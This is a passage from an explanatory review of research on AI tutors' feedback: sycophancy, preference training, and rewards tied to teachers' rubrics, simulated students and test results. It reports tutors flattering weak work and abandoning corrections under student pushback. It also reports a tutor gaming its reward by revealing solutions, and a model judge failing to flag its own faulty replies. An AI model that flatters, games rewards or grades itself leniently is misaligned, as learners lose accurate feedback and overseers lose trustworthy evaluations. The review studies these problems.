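Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, have built something similar to the loop. Their system shows a student two answers to each question and learns from which one the student chooses. It has six teaching styles to pick from:

- a rigorous prover
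- a tutor who works through examples
- a Socratic guide who asks questions
- a tutor who uses intuition and analogies
- a concise cheat-sheet
- a patient step-by-step coach

The system starts with a guess for each new student based on earlier students' choices, then adjusts it during the session. Compared with showing two styles at random, it removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable gap between the answers students saw and the ones they would have liked best.

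However, the students were simulated by a language model working from written profiles, such as one of a student who dislikes numbered lists. The model's choices matched those of two of the researchers 74% and 73% of the time, about as often as the researchers matched each other (70%). The only goal was to satisfy the simulated students' preferences, and nobody measured learning.

This design limits flattery because the system only picks among six fixed prompts and doesn't retrain the model. Students' ratings can't create a new style that praises every paragraph. But a student who prefers quick answers could still steer the system from the Socratic guide to the cheat-sheet and learn less, even if the system never praises their work.

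Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, argue that training on preferences conflicts with good tutoring in general, because learning often requires a tutor to challenge a student's mistake. They built 3,240 short conversations in which a student defends a misconception by using advanced jargon, citing class notes or asking not to be told they are wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 both sometimes gave in. GPT-5.2 withstood the jargon better than the other kinds of pressure, while Claude often gave in to it.

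The test shows that current models can abandon a correction when a student pushes back. The researchers didn't compare versions of a model trained with and without ratings, so we can't tell from this test whether ratings are the reason.

### Other reasons a tutor might flatter

Showing that training on learners' ratings makes a tutor flatter students would require comparing comments on the same essays from two copies of the tutor that differ only in that training. Meta's experiment made this kind of comparison for a general chatbot. Without a similar test of a tutor, researchers can't rule out several other causes of its flattering comments.

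Models may have learned to praise by imitating teachers. Pre-training data and example conversations contain a lot of written feedback, much of it kind. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that it started in earlier stages of training. Imitation can't easily explain why DeepSeek's model praised more than the instructors at the Spanish university, particularly on the worst answers. But the teachers in its training data may have been more generous than those instructors.

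The system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) can also make a tutor flatter students, with no further training. Naveed and Fain's objective and flattering personas all used the same model. Most tutors studied in research are general models given a system prompt. The two Berkeley tutors that Niousha and colleagues compared differed in their instructions and the steps they followed, not in any training on students' ratings.

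The prompt can't be the whole explanation either, because the Trento study found praise that the prompt hadn't requested. Knowing which remedy works doesn't identify the cause. OpenAI reduced much of the GPT-4o problem within hours by changing the system prompt, although it blames the problem on training.

Information about the student can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user before a message that invited unwarranted agreement. Such agreement became more common in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. The users were invented, but a school platform that puts a student's profile in front of each essay does much the same thing.

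A model may also have learned flattery from ratings that didn't come from students. Many developers now have a language model rate replies using a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write rubrics for 20 desirable qualities, such as empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each rubric, and again with a rubric for the opposite quality.

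After 1,000 steps, models trained for the desirable qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained for the opposite qualities. For supportiveness alone, the difference was 6 points. The researchers chose these 20 qualities because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. Among 20 randomly chosen qualities, some increased it and others reduced it. So a developer could make a tutor more flattering without consulting any students, by asking an AI rater to reward supportiveness and not defining the term.

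Students might still be worse raters than paid strangers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to choose the reply that agrees with it. A student who rates comments on their own essay is both writer and rater, and the one who wrote that Northfield's grades prove the case for uniforms presumably believes it.

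The preference data don't clearly support the conjecture. Chatbot Arena's voters judged replies to their own messages, but overall they favoured supportive replies slightly less than Anthropic's crowd-workers did. When the message made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, Arena voters favoured supportive replies by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the crowd-workers. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to settle the matter, and none of them consists of students' ratings of comments on their own work.

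## Training and designing AI feedback for learning instead of approval

Preference training makes an AI tutor write more of whatever scored highly. If students' approval is a poor score, developers could instead reward feedback that meets teachers' criteria, that gets a simulated student to answer correctly, that leads a real student to write a better draft, or that raises results on a later test. Each of these measures is closer to learning than the one before it, but also takes longer and costs more to collect.

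Most researchers have relied on easier kinds of evaluation. Of the 88 tutoring studies that Adak and colleagues reviewed, 77 assessed the quality of the teaching, but only 10 measured what people learned. Only one tested whether the learning lasted or transferred to new material.

### Rewarding what teachers look for

Google trained its LearnLM models partly on people's preferences between tutoring replies, which takes many paid judgements. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) used language models to produce the preferences instead. GPT-5 wrote good replies to wrong solutions of maths problems, and GPT-4.1 then wrote worse versions, each with a particular flaw. The researchers trained smaller models on 29,390 pairs of good and flawed replies to prefer the good one.

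A good reply had to be factually correct, show that there was a mistake, address the misunderstanding behind it, withhold the final answer and be clear. "Nice try" on its own fails because it doesn't show the student that anything is wrong. Training on these pairs should therefore make friendly replies that hide mistakes rarer, even if students like them.

Before training, the small open model Qwen3-8B gave factually correct replies 14% of the time. The best trained version did so 70% of the time, though it also received the correct solution and a note on whether the student was right. GPT-5 scored 96% but often revealed the answer. Largely for that reason, ten academics and graduate students preferred the trained model's replies to GPT-5's in 54% of a small set of comparisons. No learners used any of the tutors, and language models wrote the "student" solutions.

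Essays have no answer key, so developers reward comments that score well on a rubric. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) shows that rewarding a model only for accurate marks can make its comments worse. Under that training, the quality of the comments fell from 0.70 to 0.56 on a rubric-based scale. When training also rewarded the comments, their quality reached 0.84, about the same as GPT-5.5. The 0.84 is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers measured success on the scale they had trained for.

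A rubric score can also rise without the feedback improving, since the judge is usually another language model. In the maths study, GPT-5 rated 76% of its own replies as giving the student something to do next. A smaller model built for judging tutors rated 20% that way, and the researchers found that many of the replies left the student nothing to do. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards comments for priority, specificity and actionability. These criteria are sensible, but a detailed comment about an imaginary problem could meet all three unless the judge also checks that the problem exists.

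### Rewarding a simulated student's answers

A tutor's comment ought to help the student do something, so researchers have tried to predict what the student will do next. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored each possible tutor reply in a maths dialogue with

score = λy + (1 − λ)r.

Here y is the probability that the student's next answer will be correct, as predicted by a model trained on tutoring dialogues. GPT-4o supplied r, a rating of teaching quality rescaled from 0 to 1. The researchers set λ to 0.5 and trained a small Llama model to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies whenever their scores differed by more than 0.1.

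An invented example shows why the score needs both parts. For the Python function that crashes on an empty list, one tutor asks, "What is `len(x)` when the list is empty?" If y is 0.6 and r is 0.9, this question scores 0.75. Another tutor asks, "Does your function have a return line?" Almost any student would get that right, so y might be 0.95, but the question teaches nothing, so r is 0.3. It scores 0.625, lower than the more useful first question. If λ were 1, the second question would score higher.

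The trained tutor's replies had a predicted 65% chance of leading to a correct answer, compared with 49% for GPT-4o's replies and 45% for human tutors'. Its teaching quality was about the same as GPT-4o's. But the same predictor was used to train the tutor and to estimate the 65%, so the tutor may have learned to write replies the predictor rates highly, whether or not they help students. The dialogues also came from crowd workers tutoring GPT-3.5, which played the student. Scarlatos and colleagues call the lack of real students their most significant limitation. Their rubric has an item for encouragement but none for excessive praise, so a tutor that praises too much would not lose points for it.

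Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded whole conversations. A tutor model talked a simulated student through a maths problem, and the student model then tried the problem several times. Let S be the share of those attempts that were correct. Let J be 1 if all the AI judges accepted the tutor's teaching, and 0 if any judge objected that it had given the answer away or been unhelpful. Then

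reward = S + λ(J − 1).

If a tutor reveals the answer and the student gets every attempt right, the reward is 1 − λ. If the tutor gives hints instead, the judges approve, and the student is right five times out of eight, the reward is 0.625. Revealing the answer therefore earns the higher reward when λ is 0 but not when it is 0.5. The researchers trained tutors with several values of λ and tested them on 500 new problems.

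| Tutor | Rise in the simulated student's success rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |

With no penalty, the tutor learned to give away the solution in nine out of ten conversations, which is a clear case of gaming without flattery. The penalty made this much less common. But the simulated student attempted the same problem immediately, with the conversation still available. So even when the tutor doesn't give away the solution, a rise in S shows that it helped with that problem, not that a person would solve the next one.

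Simulated students can also be unrealistic. A language model told to act confused may already be able to solve the problem, and it may accept a hint that would baffle a fourteen-year-old. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *StudentSim* by training simulators on real people's records in chess, English writing and maths. Their chess simulators predicted a player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when it was given the player's history and told to imitate them.

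They then used a simulator to train a chess tutor. The tutor commented on a player's bad move, the simulator chose a new move, and a chess engine measured the improvement. Competitive players judged 90.5% of this tutor's comments free of misleading errors, compared with 75.7% before this training and 71.6% for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. Training with a poor simulator may therefore be worse than skipping this training.

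The simulator may not explain all of the best tutor's advantage, because that tutor's reward also included a penalty for misdescribing the board, and the GPT-5.4 version's did not. It is also unclear whether the simulator responds to advice as real players would. It switched to the recommended move 91% of the time after reading advice, which the researchers count as a success. But a language model wrote that advice after the games, and the real players never saw it, so nobody knows how often they would have followed it. Experts rated the tutor's comments, but no one tested whether the tutor improved anybody's chess.

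### Rewarding better revisions

For essays, the natural equivalent of a correct next answer is a better next draft. A developer could score both drafts and use the difference as the reward for the comment. So far, researchers have mostly used models in place of students here too. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2024 system that learned from revisions estimated by a simulator. In *FeedEval* (2026), revisions improved more with a tutor trained on high-quality comments than with one trained on poor comments, but two very small language models did the revising and a third model marked the results.

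The best evidence on real revisions comes from the trial of FeedbackWriter, the Michigan system in which teaching assistants could use AI suggestions. The trial shows which comments were associated with better revisions, though it did not train a model on those revisions. For each rubric item, GPT-4o picked out the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the requirement, and drafted either praise if it did or a question hinting at the gap if it didn't. The comment boxes stayed empty until a teaching assistant inserted something, so no suggestion reached a student by default.

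All 11 assistants worked with the system on one assignment and without it on the other. Lu and colleagues found that the assistants took about half of their comments from the AI, often edited them, and overruled 11% of its judgements. When one student wrote "substitutes" where the rubric required "substitutes in consumption", an assistant added, "What kind of substitutes are they?" Students got nearly twice as many words of feedback with the system (286 against 157), and the assistants spent about the same time with it as without it.

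Revisions were better with the AI suggestions, and they improved by about another half a percentage point for each of the AI's critical comments that an assistant adopted. Adopting more of its praise made no detectable difference. This agrees with the essay experiments in which detailed comments improved revisions and compliments mostly didn't, but it isn't an experiment on praise, because the assistants chose which comments to use.

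One weakness is that GPT-4o scored the drafts using the same rubric items it had used to write suggestions. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with about 85% of its judgements, so the scores are reasonable, but they may favour students whose feedback covered more of the items. The trial also had no group that got the AI's comments unedited, so it can't show how much the assistants' checking contributed.

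A tutor trained on revision gains could learn to supply the missing words. If it responded to the uniforms paragraph with "Replace 'proves' with 'suggests' and add that other things may have changed," the next draft would score higher even though the student had done almost no thinking. For this reason, FeedbackWriter's prompt prohibited revealing answers. A developer would need to build a similar restriction into the reward or test students on a new essay.

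### Rewarding later test results

The reward closest to learning would be students' scores on a later test taken without help. The developer would randomly assign students to different styles of comment, test everyone a few weeks later, and reward the style whose students scored higher. This is hard mainly because the signal is weak. If one style raised scores by 0.1 standard deviations, the developer would need about 1,570 students per style for an 80% chance of detecting it. A student may also get a hundred comments before the test, and a single score can't show which of them helped. A tutor could game even this reward by drilling students on the exact test questions.

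Adak and colleagues describe one system that came fairly close to being trained for learning. Chung and colleagues combined a language-model tutor with reinforcement learning that chose the next practice problem, and tried it in high schools for five months. Students who got the adaptive sequence did better on a final exam, taken without help, than students who got a fixed one. But the system learned from students' interactions during practice, and the exam was used only to check the result. Because the system adjusted the order of the problems rather than the comments, we can't tell from the trial whether the same approach would produce better comments.

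A test can also expose mistakes in teachers' criteria. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, randomly assigned 199 college students to one of two kinds of GPT-5 feedback during an online lesson. One group got encouragement and hints after a wrong answer, and the correct answer only if they kept struggling. The other group got the correct answer with an explanation right after their first attempt.

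Students found the hints more encouraging (4.4 against 4.0 out of 5) and felt that the hints supported their independence. But students scored lower on the test after using them (10.4 against 11.2 out of 20, about a third of a standard deviation). A developer who chose between the versions by how encouraging students found them would have picked the one with lower test scores.

Encouragement itself may not have been the cause, because the same group also had to wait for the answer. Students who felt more encouraged tended to score higher, and those who resubmitted answers many times tended to score lower. The test came immediately after the lesson and repeated the questions from before it, so hints might still do better over a month.

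The result casts some doubt on the training of the maths tutors above, which penalised giving the answer away. It fits the older finding that feedback works better when it includes the correct solution. It also needn't conflict with the trial in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 lowered exam results, because those students could ask for a solution before trying, while the students in Cao and colleagues' study had to commit to an answer first. Penalising tutors only when they reveal the answer before the student's first real attempt would fit both results better than penalising them whenever they reveal it.

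### Changing the prompt and the screen

A teacher who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. For essays, these might read:

> Quote the sentence with the most important problem, explain what is wrong with it, and give one next step. If nothing important is wrong, say so.

A reply that called the evidence in the uniforms paragraph compelling would plainly not have followed these instructions. They are more specific than an instruction to be objective, which made one model less swayed by users' opinions but didn't detectably improve the users' emails.

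The evidence for such instructions is encouraging but indirect. FeedbackWriter works through its rubric in this way. Among comments that pointed out problems, GPT-4.1 labelled 89% of those written with FeedbackWriter's help as giving the student something to act on, compared with 76% of those written without it. The rubric has to be explicit. Lu and colleagues replaced "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" with a requirement to explain why deadweight loss exists and mention that it is large, because GPT-4o lacked the context to know what "thorough" meant in that course. In the web development course, however, asking GPT-4o to identify problems without suggesting fixes worked at least as well as asking for both. Identifying a problem may therefore matter more than explaining how to fix it, at least when students can run their code.

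*From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* describes Writor, a tool that gives feedback on an essay but doesn't write any text that a student could paste into it. Thirty writing teachers, tutors and AI researchers reviewed Writor and considered its feedback as good as or better than that of ordinary chatbots. Teachers who were sceptical of AI liked it most. The study didn't test it on students.

An AI tool can separate the mark from the comments by showing the comments first and the mark only after the student revises, or not at all. The best evidence for this is Lipnevich and Smith's essay experiment, though a grade from a computer did much less harm there than one from an instructor. A low score can also prompt more revision. In the FeedbackWriter trial, the provisional mark students saw on their first draft had no clear relation to the quality of the second. Hiding an AI's mark is still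 worthwhile as an easy precaution, especially because the mark is so often too high for weak essays, but the evidence doesn't show that hiding it will improve students' writing.

There is firmer evidence for hiding the student's identity, though only as a way to reduce unequal praise. Models change their feedback on identical essays when the prompt describes the student, so a platform can remove that cause of unequal praise by leaving those details out. It can't remove clues within the essay itself. A student who needs simpler language may want the model to know, but could ask for it directly without the platform labeling every essay.

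### Kind but correct under pressure

Good instructions don't help much if the tutor abandons a correction as soon as the student objects. Kasneci and Kasneci's EduFrameTrap tests for this with conversations in which a student defends a misconception, and scores only the tutor's reply after the student pushes back. Across the two models tested, about 14% of those replies endorsed the misconception or blurred the correction. The table shows how often this happened under each kind of pressure.

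| How the student pushed back | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Used advanced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cited notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked not to be told they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

Judging these replies is difficult because a polite correction can look like politely giving in. GPT-5.2, one of the two judges, flagged none of its own replies, although 322 of them were labelled failures in the end. The researchers decided every case in which the judges disagreed. They also checked 98 replies on which the judges agreed, and changed 10 from a pass to a failure.

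Kasneci and Kasneci consider the objection that firm correction can discourage students, so softening it may be good teaching. They accept that tact, hedging and respect for a course's conventions can all be appropriate. They count a tutor as failing only if it endorses or substantially blurs a misconception after the student has pressed for agreement. This definition is a good answer to the charge that they penalise kindness, but it doesn't show that students learn more when the tutor holds firm, which they say still needs testing.

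A tutor that never changed its position would also get a perfect score, since the student is always wrong by the standards of an introductory course. Real students are sometimes right, and a test that included some students with sound objections would distinguish accurate tutors from those that never change their position.

### What developers promise

The large developers already tell their models to be honest about people's work. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, asks them to act as a firm sounding board and not to dole out praise. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rules out flattery and empty validation. In 2025, OpenAI also released study mode in ChatGPT, Anthropic released learning mode in Claude, and Google released Guided Learning in Gemini. These modes use questions to lead students towards an answer. They mainly address the problem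 of models doing students' work for them, and a model that asks excellent questions can still praise weak writing.

Models also may not follow their developers' rules, and Vennemeyer and colleagues still found excessive praise from both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' test of tutoring models, Google's LearnLM almost never gave away a solution, but it raised the simulated student's success by less than 5 points. Students also have to use a tutor to learn from it, and Adak and colleagues cite research in which long-term access to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, did not automatically lead to substantive tutoring conversations.

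### Invented faults and needless harshness

Training an AI tutor to praise less may produce one that finds fault with everything. Language models already reject a good deal of working code, and some students believe comments about errors that aren't there. The teaching assistants who used FeedbackWriter noticed that the AI was stricter than they were, and they preferred this because they could easily check a false criticism. One said, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." Students working alone are much less able to check whether a criticism is correct.

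Training can make feedback less accurate. Petukhova and colleagues first had their models imitate good replies to both right and wrong solutions, so that the models wouldn't always assume a mistake. They then trained the models on 29,390 preference pairs, all of which concerned wrong solutions. After this second stage, the share of GPT-4.1-nano's replies that were factually sound fell from 93% to 63% on correct solutions and from 76% to 71% on wrong ones. The model may have learned to look for mistakes everywhere, but the paper doesn't report how many of the new errors were claims of mistakes that didn't exist. Qwen3-8B, given the same information about the right answer, hardly changed on correct solutions (78% to 76%).

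The remedy for false criticism is to train and test the tutor on good work as well as flawed work, and to count false alarms as well as missed faults. For programs, the tutor can run the code's tests before it criticises. For essays, requiring the tutor to quote the faulty sentence at least gives the student something to check, and allowing it to report no important problem means it doesn't have to invent one.

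Harsh feedback is also a mistake, because cold wording doesn't make criticism more accurate and can lead people to ignore it. An AI tutor can leave out unearned praise and still tell students that the standard is high and that they can meet it. Students were more willing to revise when teachers told them this, but nobody has yet shown that it works as well coming from a model.
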